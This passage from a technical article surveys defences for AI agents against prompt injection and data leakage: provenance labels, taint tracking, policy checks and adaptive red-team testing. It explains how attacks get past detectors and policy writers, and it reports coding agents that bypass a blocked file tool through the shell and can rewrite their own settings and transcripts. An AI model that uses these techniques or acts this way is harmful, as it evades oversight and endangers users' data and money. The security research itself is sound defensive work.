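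The same tool also labels every file as trusted, whoever wrote it. In the formal version of FIDES, anything a tool writes gets a label, so untrusted text that the agent saves is still untrusted when the agent reads it later. A developer who gives each tool one fixed label loses this protection. The example partly makes up for this loss by blocking the agent from writing files once it has read untrusted text, but other people can still put untrusted text in the repository.

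The service that supplies the data can provide the labels instead. According to Microsoft, GitHub's MCP server can now label material from public repositories as public and untrusted, and material from private ones as private and trusted. The server can reliably check whether a repository is private, but that doesn't establish who wrote the text in it. If an employee pasted a customer's bug report into a private repository, the label would mark the customer's words as trusted.

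For servers without labels, Microsoft has released a gateway that sits between the agent and the server. Someone still has to describe each tool's output, write a function that calculates the labels, and choose or write a policy. Using the hints that MCP tools can already carry takes less work. For example, the harness can treat results as untrusted if the tool reads from the open internet, and as private if it requires a login. These guesses are cautious and would make a better default for unlabelled tools than "trusted and public", but they depend on the tool's maker supplying the hints honestly.

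GitHub Copilot's command-line version has experimental support for these labels, but so far it enforces policies only for some of the tools on GitHub's own server. Companies that use other servers therefore can't assume that the labels protect them.

Finer labels would also let agents make better use of their data. An AgentDojo task asks for a password-reset link from the user's mailbox, which also contains an email from an impostor. With one label for all email text, FIDES could not distinguish the real sender from the impostor. Mail servers can often verify that an email came from the domain it names, and Costa and colleagues suggest using this check to label the sender's address as trusted. But a verified address doesn't make the rest of the email safe. An attacker who hacked Brandt Paper's account could send an invoice from the right address.

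### Text that arrives through the user

FIDES and Prudentia assume that the user's messages and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. Kim and colleagues list tool descriptions as a route for attacks, because whoever publishes a tool can put instructions to the model in its description. FIDES would treat those instructions as trusted. A company that uses either system therefore has to check each tool, and each later update, before connecting it.

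The user's messages are harder to check. Under the normal labels, the hostile prompt in Anthropic's phishing exercise would have counted as trusted text from the user, so the first policy would have allowed the agent to follow it. The second policy could still have stopped the agent from sending out the employee's credentials, if they were labelled secret and the company had not allowed declassification in trusted conversations.

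Costa and colleagues allow other starting labels, so a harness could mark pasted text as untrusted if it can tell what the user pasted. But developers often paste error messages and instructions into coding agents. If each paste made the conversation untrusted, the agent would have to ask before nearly every command, and users would soon get used to approving them.

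## Tracking which inputs influenced a model's output

FIDES gives a model's output the combined label of everything in the conversation, because the harness can't determine which parts the model used. In an ordinary program, a taint tracker (software that carries labels from data to everything computed from it) can follow the code. If the program computes `total = price + tax`, the tracker gives `total` the labels of `price` and `tax`, but not the label of a customer's address stored elsewhere in memory. A language model has no such code to follow. DAPLab's *GIF* (2026), a project page from Columbia University, points out that any input token can influence any output token.

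### How a conversation loses its permissions

Suppose the invoice agent follows the same rule, without FIDES's variables, and an employee makes four requests in one conversation.

| Request | What the agent needs | Label on its next action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the email from Brandt Paper | The email | Untrusted, public | Allowed |
| Compare the bank balance with last month's | Two bank statements | Untrusted, secret | Allowed |
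| Pay the rent to the landlord's account on the supplier list | The request and the list | Untrusted, secret | Blocked, because a payment needs a trusted decision |
| Tell the landlord that the office is closed on Monday | The request | Untrusted, secret | Blocked, because secret text may not leave the company |

The last two requests have nothing to do with Brandt Paper or the bank balance. The policy blocks them only because the model read about both earlier. Researchers call this over-tainting, or label creep. Starting a new conversation for each request would clear the labels, but the agent would also lose any earlier information it needed.

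Costa and colleagues describe the rule as sound but possibly too conservative. Nobody has found a generally accepted replacement. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (May 2026) calls how labels move through models an open problem, and concludes that for now a system can assume only that an output carries the labels of all its inputs. *SPA* (August 2026), a design for agents that work across several requests, still labels its quarantined model's output this way.

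### Guaranteed and estimated labels

Software can guarantee a more precise label by controlling what the model reads before it writes the output, as FIDES does when it keeps an email in a variable. If the model instead reads everything, another component can estimate such a label by judging afterward which parts mattered.

An estimated label affects what the agent is allowed to do, and the component that estimates it is often a model too. If that component labels a payment as uninfluenced by a hostile email, the payment goes ahead. The email's sender therefore has a reason to influence the label, and may be able to, because the component usually takes the email as input.

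Supporters of more precise labels reply that a strict rule gives no protection once people switch it off. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *RTBAS* that constant requests for confirmation may lead tired users to abandon the system. Their warning is about products that ask users to confirm every tool call, but a strict label rule would soon produce nearly as many requests.

### Answering again from fewer documents

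Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, found a way to get a guaranteed label from an unreliable estimate:

1. The model answers the question using all the documents.
2. The system picks a less restrictive label, such as "trusted", and sets aside every document that this label does not cover.
3. It calculates how likely the model would have been to give the same answer from the remaining documents. If the answer is almost as likely, the system accepts the label.
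4. The model answers again from the remaining documents only. The system discards the first answer and returns the second with the new label.

The test in the third step is:

```
U(y | x, C) - U(y | x, C') ≤ λ
```

Here x is the question, y is the first answer, C is the full set of documents and C' is the remaining set. U is the negative of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, so a higher U means a better prediction. The designer chooses λ, the largest acceptable loss.

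A hostile document can mislead this test and make the answer worse, but the label is still correct because the model wrote the second answer without seeing the documents that the system had set aside.

The method identifies which documents are enough to reproduce the first answer, but it does not establish what influenced that answer. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to record agents' work, similarly distinguishes data that influences a decision from evidence that supports it. If a trusted document repeats a stranger's claim, the system can label the answer as trusted. Siddiqui and colleagues present this as a natural way for a trusted person to endorse information, but it also means that an employee endorses a false account number by copying it into the supplier database.

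The tests used two Llama 2 models, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. In 20 of 40 short agent conversations, the answer didn't need the untrusted document. The method improved the label in 17 of these 20 with the smaller model and 19 with the larger one. Asking the model which documents had mattered improved the label in 9 with the smaller model and 16 with the larger one.

News articles were harder. A better label was possible for 647 questions, and the system found it for 57% of them with the smaller model and 39% with the larger. Among the labels it improved, 23% with the smaller model and 19% with the larger left out a document that the answer needed. In those cases the system writes the answer without that document, whereas a system that only attached labels would fail to record the document's influence on the answer.

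With only two labels, the method needs one extra test and one extra answer. The number of additional model calls grows quickly with more labels, and Zhong and colleagues put the number at 16 to 64 for a typical scheme with four to six levels. An attacker can also make the method useless without breaking it by adding distracting text that prevents the system from ever improving the label.

### Hiding what the next step does not need

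RTBAS, which Zhong and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University, applies a similar idea to tool calls. Before the agent's next step, a screener selects the parts of the conversation that the step needs. The harness joins their labels and hides everything with a label more restrictive than the joined one. The model then writes its tool calls from what is left, and the harness checks them against the policy. The user can still approve a call that fails.

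For the rent payment, the screener should select the employee's request and the supplier list. The harness would then hide the email and the bank statements, and the payment would pass.

The team built two screeners. One is a language model that lists the relevant parts of the input. The other uses attention scores, which indicate how strongly each part of an input affects each part of an output. After the agent drafts a message, a small open-weights model calculates the scores, and a trained classifier uses them to predict which parts of the input the draft depended on. The classifier was right 81% of the time in an offline test.

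Zhong and colleagues say that a screener's mistakes cannot compromise security, because the harness hides whatever the label doesn't cover. This is true of the text the model reads, but the screener reads the whole conversation, including any hostile text, and its choice determines what the model doesn't see. Suppose the finance manager has left a confidential note not to pay a certain supplier. If an email misleads the screener into ignoring the note, the harness will hide the note as secret and the agent may pay the supplier. The decision would still count as trusted, because the model read only trusted text.

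On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. It failed to track an injection in one test case because the injection was in text labelled as the user's own. Without attacks, the agent completed 10% fewer tasks with the model as screener and 7.4% fewer with the attention-based screener. It completed only 22% and 33% of the Slack tasks, respectively, because many of them require acting on content from an untrusted website. The attention-based screener's results may overstate its performance because its classifier was trained on 40 AgentDojo cases.

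A second test measured how well RTBAS decides when to ask the user about private data, in 37 shopping, payment and flight-booking tasks.

| Method | Unnecessary confirmations | Missed confirmations |
|---|---|---|
| Hide all private data and never ask | 0 | 19 |
| Ask before every call | 11 | 0 |
| RTBAS, model as screener | 3 | 4 |
| RTBAS, attention | 6 | 4 |

The paper swaps its definitions of these two errors, but its discussion of the results makes clear which is which. Hiding data that a call needed without asking the user also counts as a missed confirmation, so not every missed confirmation is a leak. RTBAS roughly doubled cost and time. With the model as screener, an average banking task went from 1.5 US cents and 4.4 seconds to 3.2 cents and 9.7 seconds.

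### Measuring influence inside the model

Other researchers let the model read everything and try to measure what it used. *GIF* (2026), the paper from the Columbia project, calculates how much small changes to a piece of input would change the output. In one example, an address in the user's notes had no effect, and GIF measured its influence as zero, whereas a measure based on attention in the model's last layer would have given 9%. GIF's guarantee applies only to small changes around one particular input.

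*Sightline* (November 2026) also estimates influence from attention. In an agent with information-flow control, it removed about half of the labels that came from inputs the output had not used. For a closed model, it uses the attention of an open one, with about the same accuracy. The paper also includes a computer-checked proof that weak attention or low sensitivity cannot certify that an input had no effect. The labels that remain after pruning are therefore more useful, but they are still estimates.

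### Reconstructing the flow from a log

Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, describe NeuroTaint, which examines an agent's log after the run. It builds a graph that connects tools that bring in outside text to later calls with consequences, such as sending an email. It saves labels with anything the agent stores in memory, so it can connect a document from one session to a report written days later. For each consequential call, it looks for evidence in this order:

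- A random marker that NeuroTaint added to the outside text appears in the call.
- The text and the call share enough characters in the same order.
- A numerical comparison finds that they have similar meanings, either as a whole or in part.
- A language model judges that the agent would not have made the call if the outside text had been neutral.

The last check can detect influence even when no text was copied, for example when a web page makes the agent choose a different tool. But its result is a model's prediction about a log that contains the attacker's words, and the same model produces the confidence score.

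Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios, half of which included a real flow from outside text to a consequential call. NeuroTaint missed 13 flows and raised 16 false alarms, while their version of FIDES missed 92 and raised 106. The audit averaged 0.25 seconds per run, and each query to the judging model used about 457 tokens.

This comparison probably makes NeuroTaint look better than it is. FIDES flagged nothing in four of the 20 agent frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its misses and suggests a problem with the set-up. Many of its false alarms are also expected, because FIDES is strict and blocks actions that untrusted text might have influenced. Cai and colleagues also used a stricter similarity threshold, 0.95 instead of 0.60, for what they call safe-control policies. If these policies applied to the scenarios without a flow, as the name suggests, NeuroTaint had an advantage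 it would not have in real use.

An audit after the run could help the invoice company find out which email supplied a false account number, but it can't stop a payment.

### Asking the agent where a value came from

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) estimates the origin of each tool argument before the call runs. The system learns from earlier legitimate runs and has three layers. First, a classifier compares the sequence of calls and the sources of their arguments with those runs, then allows the call, blocks it or passes it to the second layer, which allows known values from trusted sources. A language model decides the remaining cases by comparing the proposed action with the user's request.

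A payment to a familiar account number from the supplier database should pass one of the first two layers. A new number from an email would probably reach the language model.

The harness adds fields to every tool call, and the agent itself fills in where each value came from and whether it copied, derived or generated it. Sequeira and Iqbal don't fully trust these reports, and they assume that hostile text can compromise the model during a run. A hijacked agent could therefore report a false source. The second layer limits the damage by also requiring a known value, but the first layer relies on the reported sources too.

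On AgentDojo and AgentDyn combined, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of the injections that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs. About one in 18 of those injections still got through, which is too many for an agent that can spend money, unless a firm limit also applies to its payments.

### Combining origins with the user's authority

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) adds a second test, which is whether the user authorised the action. Just before a call runs, the harness freezes its arguments and matches them to values it has already recorded, producing a graph of how data reached the call. A path check blocks an unsafe call if untrusted or secret data can reach it through the graph. A separate check compares the call with a capability, which ordinary software derives from the user's authenticated request. The capability limits the purpose, resources,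 arguments and budget, and the model's text cannot widen it.

In the certified version of PACE, a call must pass both the path check and the capability check. This version guarantees separation from untrusted data only along the paths in the graph, so the guarantee does not cover text that the model has rewritten without a recorded origin. The experiments used a looser version, which can allow a call that the path check blocked if the capability check accepts it. Allowing such a call can break the guaranteed separation.

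The team loosened the system because of the results for the separate checks. Those tests used a subset of AgentDojo, with the open-weights model Qwen 3.8 27B as the agent.

| Checks | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% |
| Path check only | 0% | 13.6% |
| Capability check only | 0% | 64.6% |
| Complete tested version | 0% | 67.2% |

These figures strongly support the argument that people would switch off a strict rule. The path check alone reduced the number of tasks the agent completed by more than four-fifths, and the agent completed none of AgentDyn's harder tasks. The capability check stopped the same attacks while preventing much less of the agent's work. Tracking origins therefore added no measurable security in this test, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that no result shows a unique security benefit from the full combination.

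The capability check can't verify an account number if the request doesn't include one, and rules that a model drafts from the request alone have the same limitation.

Across eight benchmarks and three families of models, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. On AgentDojo, the most successful group of attacks against an OpenAI GPT-5.6 model still succeeded 8.1% of the time. A small adaptive search for attacks on 30 cases succeeded in 21 without a defence and in none with PACE, but with so few cases, that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 11.4%.

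### Private data and ordinary requests

Private information can also leak without an injection. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) studied how outsiders can get a personal assistant to reveal its user's secrets through ordinary requests. Existing defences often instruct the model to seek consent when somebody asks for information. But the model did not recognise some messages as requests for information, for example when they looked like shared work on a document, so it never asked for consent. With one such defence, the assistant leaked at most 3.0% of private items in the attacks the defence was designed for, but between 43.8% and 75.6% in the new ones.

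The team's own system, FlowSeal, labels records by source, so the agent does not have to recognise what is sensitive. Software outside the model intercepts every attempt to write or share something and checks the destination and the labels. When necessary, a separate model call compares the proposed output with the protected records to judge whether the output reveals them. This call does not include the conversation, so the model does not receive the outsider's arguments directly.

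FlowSeal guarantees that the check takes place, but the check's result can depend on a model's estimate. In the shared-document attack, FlowSeal reduced the leak rate from 52.2% to 0.5%, and the rate stayed at or below 3.3% in all the tests. With FlowSeal, the assistant completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best alternative. In a test with live Gmail and Notion accounts, the rate of leaks through an agent's choice of edits was 34.7% under another defence and zero under FlowSeal.

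Shim and colleagues leave prompt injection out of scope, partly because recent models resist it better. That is a large exclusion for an agent that reads email from strangers, because an injected instruction could shape the output that the separate model judges.

### Recognising a credential in the output

A tracker can find a copied key by comparing text, but it has more difficulty once the model has changed the text. NeuroTaint's results show this difference for outside text in general, not just credentials. It found all 15 flows in which its marker survived and all 45 that it could identify from shared text. It missed 10 of the 85 flows that it had to recognise by meaning, mostly after repeated paraphrasing. NeuroTaint excludes text disguised with lookalike characters.

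PACE compares tool arguments with registered secrets and with a fixed set of re-encoded versions of each. Li and colleagues say this set does not cover paraphrase, translation or a secret split into fragments, and they leave such cases to future work. FlowSeal's model call is meant to recognise paraphrased information, but the paper's main example is a medical diagnosis, not a key.

The method of Siddiqui and colleagues does not have to recognise the key. If the system sets aside the only document that contains it, the model writes its second answer without having read the key.

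## Testing whether the separation holds

Suppose the invoice company has put its bank token in a broker, moved the supplier list to a server and written its own payment rules. A reviewer has to find out whether the agent can get around any of these controls. The reviewer can do much of this with access to the machine and a complete list of paths, without attempting any attacks.

### Listing the paths

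The reviewer names the component outside the model that blocks each path by which the agent could read a secret, write a permission rule, issue a token or send data out. A path is still open if only the system prompt forbids it.

| What the agent might do | Paths to check | What should close them |
|---|---|---|
| Read a secret | Environment variables, files, the cloud metadata address, error messages from the bank | A broker on another machine, and the sandbox's file and network limits |
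| Write a rule | The supplier list, stored approvals, the settings of every agent on the machine | Storage that the agent cannot write to |
| Issue a token | Signing keys in shared storage, services that sign on request | A signing service that checks each token first |
| Send data out | Email, web requests, links and images, every function of an approved service | A proxy that checks the destination, the credential and the contents |

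Each component in the last column must then meet the three conditions for a reference monitor: always invoked, tamperproof, and small enough to verify. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) used these conditions to examine the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. They ran all three on the same model, GPT-6.1 Sol, in containers with no route to the internet.

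Gemini CLI failed the "always invoked" condition. Its file tool blocked writes outside the project folder, even in the most permissive mode, but a shell command could write there. In all five runs with a real model and no attacker, the model used the shell to write a file outside the folder, four times after the file tool had blocked it.

In the most permissive mode, all three agents could edit their own settings files. The team did not show that the products would load the changes, so a reviewer should test both whether the agent can write to the file and whether the product loads the change. All three products also accepted a forged record in a saved session and presented it to the model as a message from the user, so an approval that exists only in such a record is easy to forge.

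Claude Code and Codex CLI can have a model review actions before they run, which makes the check hard to verify. When the reviewing model gave a malformed reply or none, both products correctly blocked the action. But the reviewing model reads text that the agent wrote, and Codex CLI stores the verdict in a file that the agent can edit.

### Replacing the model with a script

A test can fail to reveal a missing check if the model never attempts the action the check should block. In one experiment, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Claude Code all allowed a shell command to reach an internal server. In runs with the real model, Codex CLI's agent reached the server five times out of five, Gemini CLI's reached it once, and Claude Code's never tried. A reviewer who ran only the Claude Code test might have recorded a pass, although nothing in the harness would have stopped the request.

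The team therefore also replaced the model with a script that requested the forbidden action directly. They counted a block only after confirming that the agent had attempted the action. This is the right way to test a boundary that should hold whatever the model does.

*KedgeFlow* (2026), which describes a control system for company agents, includes twelve tests with a scripted, compromised agent. In one, the testers deliberately set a permissive policy. The harmful action was validly authorized and went through, because tying a credential to the exact action approved doesn't help if the policy approves the wrong action. The invoice company's script should include harmful payments that its rules allow, such as ten payments of 4,900 euros to a listed supplier, so the company can find out how much it could lose.

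### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

Inspection covers only the paths the reviewer thought of. It also can't show how a model will behave when it writes rules or reads a hostile email, so the reviewer has to measure that by running attacks.

Most published figures come from fixed sets of attacks. Adaptive attackers know the defence and revise each attempt after seeing the result. They got past most of the model-level defences that had done well on fixed sets.

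Against a defence outside the model, rewording an email is not enough. The attacker has to find a harmful action that the policy permits, or corrupt something that the policy relies on. The test protocol that Narisetty and colleagues propose therefore covers several classes of attack:

- optimising the attack text against the installed defence
- falsifying the labels that record where data came from
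- deceiving the user who has to approve an action
- looking for leaks through side channels.

In June 2026 they carried out part of this protocol on Progent, in which a model drafts rules that ordinary code enforces. They used a small open-weights model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both the agent and the rule writer. They combined eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings with all the planted instructions for that setting, and ran the whole study three times. Their adaptive attack described the harmful action as a routine step that somebody had already authorised, so that the rule-writing model would permit it.

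| Setting | Attack success, no defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent withstood the adaptive attack, but the attack was weak. It did worse on average than the standard attack, probably because the milder wording meant for the rule writer also made the agent less likely to obey. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that the attack's poor results may be due as much to its weakness as to Progent's defence.

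The office-work row provides no evidence about Progent, because the small model ignored the planted instructions even without a defence. Without that row, the averages are about 39%, 6% and 4%. The three runs agreed closely, so the result is reproducible, but they repeated the same cases and don't show whether it would hold for other tasks.

The team tried only one hand-written attack template and did not use automated optimisation to improve it. They also did not test attacks that stay within the agent's permitted actions, which they name as the next study. Those attacks matter most for the invoice agent, because they include a false account number on an ordinary invoice. The test is independent of Progent's developers but not of the general approach, because the researchers' company, LaunchSafe, builds security tools on the same principle.

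### Attackers that learn from each attempt

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates the adaptive attacker. Over six rounds, a model writes an attack, plants it in material the agent will read, and revises it based on how many times it worked. The model isn't told which defence the agent uses, so it has less information than the attacker in Narisetty and colleagues' protocol, but it is a realistic stand-in for an outsider who can count the payments that arrive.

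A detector called PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o mini, but 28.0% of AutoDojo's attacks succeeded. In one case, the user asked the agent to pay a bill. The attack looked like ordinary billing details and contained no obvious instruction, so the detector let it through and the agent paid the attacker, which could also happen at the invoice company.

Progent did much better, as did CaMeL, which tracks where each value came from. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, followed by AutoDojo's success rate.

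| Model | No defence | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 66.7% / 52.4% | 63.2% / 7.7% | 26.3% / 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.2% / 8.7% | 73.7% / 1.5% | 52.6% / 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% / 34.7% | 57.9% / 3.6% | 28.1% / 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% / 16.5% | 78.9% / 4.6% | 38.6% / 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% / 1.8% | 63.2% / 0.5% | 40.4% / 0.5% |

Attacks on CaMeL succeeded only in the travel setting, and none succeeded in banking or Slack with any of the five models. This is the strongest evidence for CaMeL from adaptive attacks so far, but CaMeL also reduced the task completion rate by 25 to 51 percentage points.

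The figures for Progent are probably too low. To save money, Ma and colleagues developed the attacks against a different rule-writing model from the one in the final test. AutoDojo also has to produce a new attack, whereas a real attacker could reuse an old one. Against Progent with GPT-4o mini, the old fixed attack did slightly better (8.2%). They ran each test once and warn against drawing conclusions from small differences. The Claude Haiku row shows little about either defence, because that model resisted nearly all the attacks unaided.

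Another adaptive test suggests that policy writing is the weak spot. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) describes a system that fixes a policy in advance and prevents the model from generating any action outside it. An attacker who knew the defence never succeeded when the policies were correct. When a model selected the policy, the attacker succeeded in about 10% of banking scenarios and in none of the other three settings.

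Label checks were less effective in *A2M* (2026), which tested optimised attacks through third-party tools on one model, GLM-4.6. With checks modelled on FIDES, three classes of attack still succeeded between 11.1% and 22.9% of the time. An attack that inflates the agent's running costs still multiplied them by 9.0, down from 32.4 without the checks. FIDES itself may not fail as often, since the test used a system modelled on it and only one way of setting the policies. Still, the results show that adding label checks does not guarantee the near-zero attack success rates found in fixed tests.

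### Why attack rates need task rates beside them

An agent that refuses every request is perfectly secure, so a security figure is of little use without the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed. *AgentDyn*, the benchmark of harder tasks by Li and colleagues, shows how far the two measures can diverge. It uses a fixed set of 560 attack cases.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | With Progent | Attack success, no defence | With Progent |
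|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 6.7% | 37.8% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 25.0% | 20.6% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60.0% | 13.3% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 3.3% | 11.9% | 0.5% |

CaMeL completed none of these tasks. Progent failed more gradually, as mistakes in its permissions accumulated over a long task until it blocked almost every useful tool.

The benchmark uses older models because developers have probably trained newer ones on its attack template. The agents are also instructed to finish without asking the user for confirmation, which keeps the automated test running but removes a safeguard that a company might rely on.

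An agent that completes few tasks can still be vulnerable to attack. When Ma and colleagues ran AutoDojo on the AgentDyn tasks, an agent with Progent and GPT-4o mini completed only 6.7% of the tasks when it wasn't under attack, yet 12.7% of the attacks succeeded.

The report should also include the number of approval requests, as Narisetty and colleagues recommend. A system can score well on both security and tasks by asking the user about everything, but it then depends on a person who has stopped reading the prompts.

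### What zero failures proves

The 3.7% upper bound on unauthorised use of CapSeal, where Jin and colleagues observed none, comes from the Wilson method. For zero failures in n trials, the method reduces to a short formula:

```
upper bound = z² / (n + z²),   with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence

100 trials:     3.84 / 103.84   = 3.7%
1,000 trials:   3.84 / 1,003.84 = 0.38%
```

Jin and colleagues' bound therefore matches zero failures in 100 trials. If the true failure rate were 3.7%, a tester would still see no failures in 100 trials about 2% of the time. Running ten times as many trials without a failure would reduce the bound to roughly a tenth, and reaching 0.1% would take about 3,800.

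At a rate of 0.38%, a thousand hostile emails would still produce about four successes.

A perfect record over very few trials is weak evidence. In the *Ring-0* experiments, Li and colleagues ran each real-model test five times. Even when a result occurred in all five runs, the lower bound on its true rate was only 57%, so they report seeing no exception in five runs rather than claiming that the result always holds.

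The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the attacks the system will face. If the trials are 100 runs of one prompt, the bound applies only to that prompt and not to new attacks. An adaptive attacker looks for a case where the separation fails, however rare such cases are in the test set.

For a simple check in code, such as a few lines that compare an account number with a list, reading the code and running a handful of scripted cases gives better evidence than counting results from a thousand emails. Statistics are useful where a model's behaviour affects the outcome.

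### Measuring what actually arrived

Benchmark results can also be wrong. AgentDojo scored some blocked tool calls as successful attacks, which made FIDES look worse than it was. Scoring a successful attack as blocked is more dangerous, because people are less likely to investigate it.

Singh and Srinivasa (2026) found errors of this kind in their own study, *Where Agent Defenses Fail*. Their agent had to upload a status report from a sandbox with no network access, so a program on the host sent approved requests on its behalf. An injected instruction told the agent to add a secret to the report. The researchers put a new fake secret in each run and checked what the receiving server got, instead of relying on the security controls' logs.

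With the sandbox alone, the tests showed no harm, but the agent succeeded in only 6 of 8 harmless runs in one set and 12 of 24 in another because it could not upload anything. Adding the host program made uploads work but also let the secret out, because the rule checked only the destination. Another check blocked requests containing a complete line from the secret file, but two attacks got past it by sending only part of the line.

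In a separate set of 72 runs, the success check the researchers had set in advance missed three disclosures, which they found later by decoding the data. A log of the host program's decisions would have contained only approved requests to an approved server.

They then tried specifying exactly what the report could contain. This blocked both attacks, but also two harmless reports with slightly different formatting. When they standardised the formatting before checking it, the system accepted the harmless reports and still rejected the attacks. That last result comes from four runs. The study also used small sets of tasks throughout, so it shows how such controls can fail but doesn't measure how often they do.

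*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) scored each run twice. Code checked for specific effects, and a language model separately read the record of what the agent had done. Across 19 models, the average attack success rate was 15.4% according to the code and 19.6% according to the language model. Code can miss an effect it wasn't written to look for, and a language model can misread the record, so it makes sense to have a person read the cases where they disagree.

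### Watching the system in use

A successful test applies only to the system as it was when tested. Anthropic warns that the operator of a remote tool can change the tool's behaviour at any time after a company approves it. The company therefore has to repeat the tests whenever a tool, model or settings file changes, and monitor the system between tests.

Isolation makes this harder because the virtual machine that contains Claude Cowork's agent also keeps out a company's endpoint detection software. Anthropic advises anyone building a similar product to plan for this problem early.

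Event logs that administrators can retrieve afterwards may not help much either. If a hostile tool result leads the agent to send data out, the log records a successful, authorised call. A stolen credential causes the same problem, because the service receives a valid token and has no obvious reason to reject it. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool results before the model reads them, although this adds delay and misses some attacks.

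The record of the agent's actions also has to be out of its reach. In Li and colleagues' *Ring-0* experiments, Claude Code and Codex CLI could both rewrite their own session transcripts in the most permissive mode. An investigator who relied on such a transcript would be using evidence the agent may have altered.

The invoice company can keep the broker's log on a separate machine and compare it with the bank statement every day. If a payment is on the statement but not in the log, someone is probably using the token without going through the broker. A payment that a hijacked agent made through the broker will be in both, so the comparison won't catch it, and the accounts staff will have to notice that the goods never arrived.
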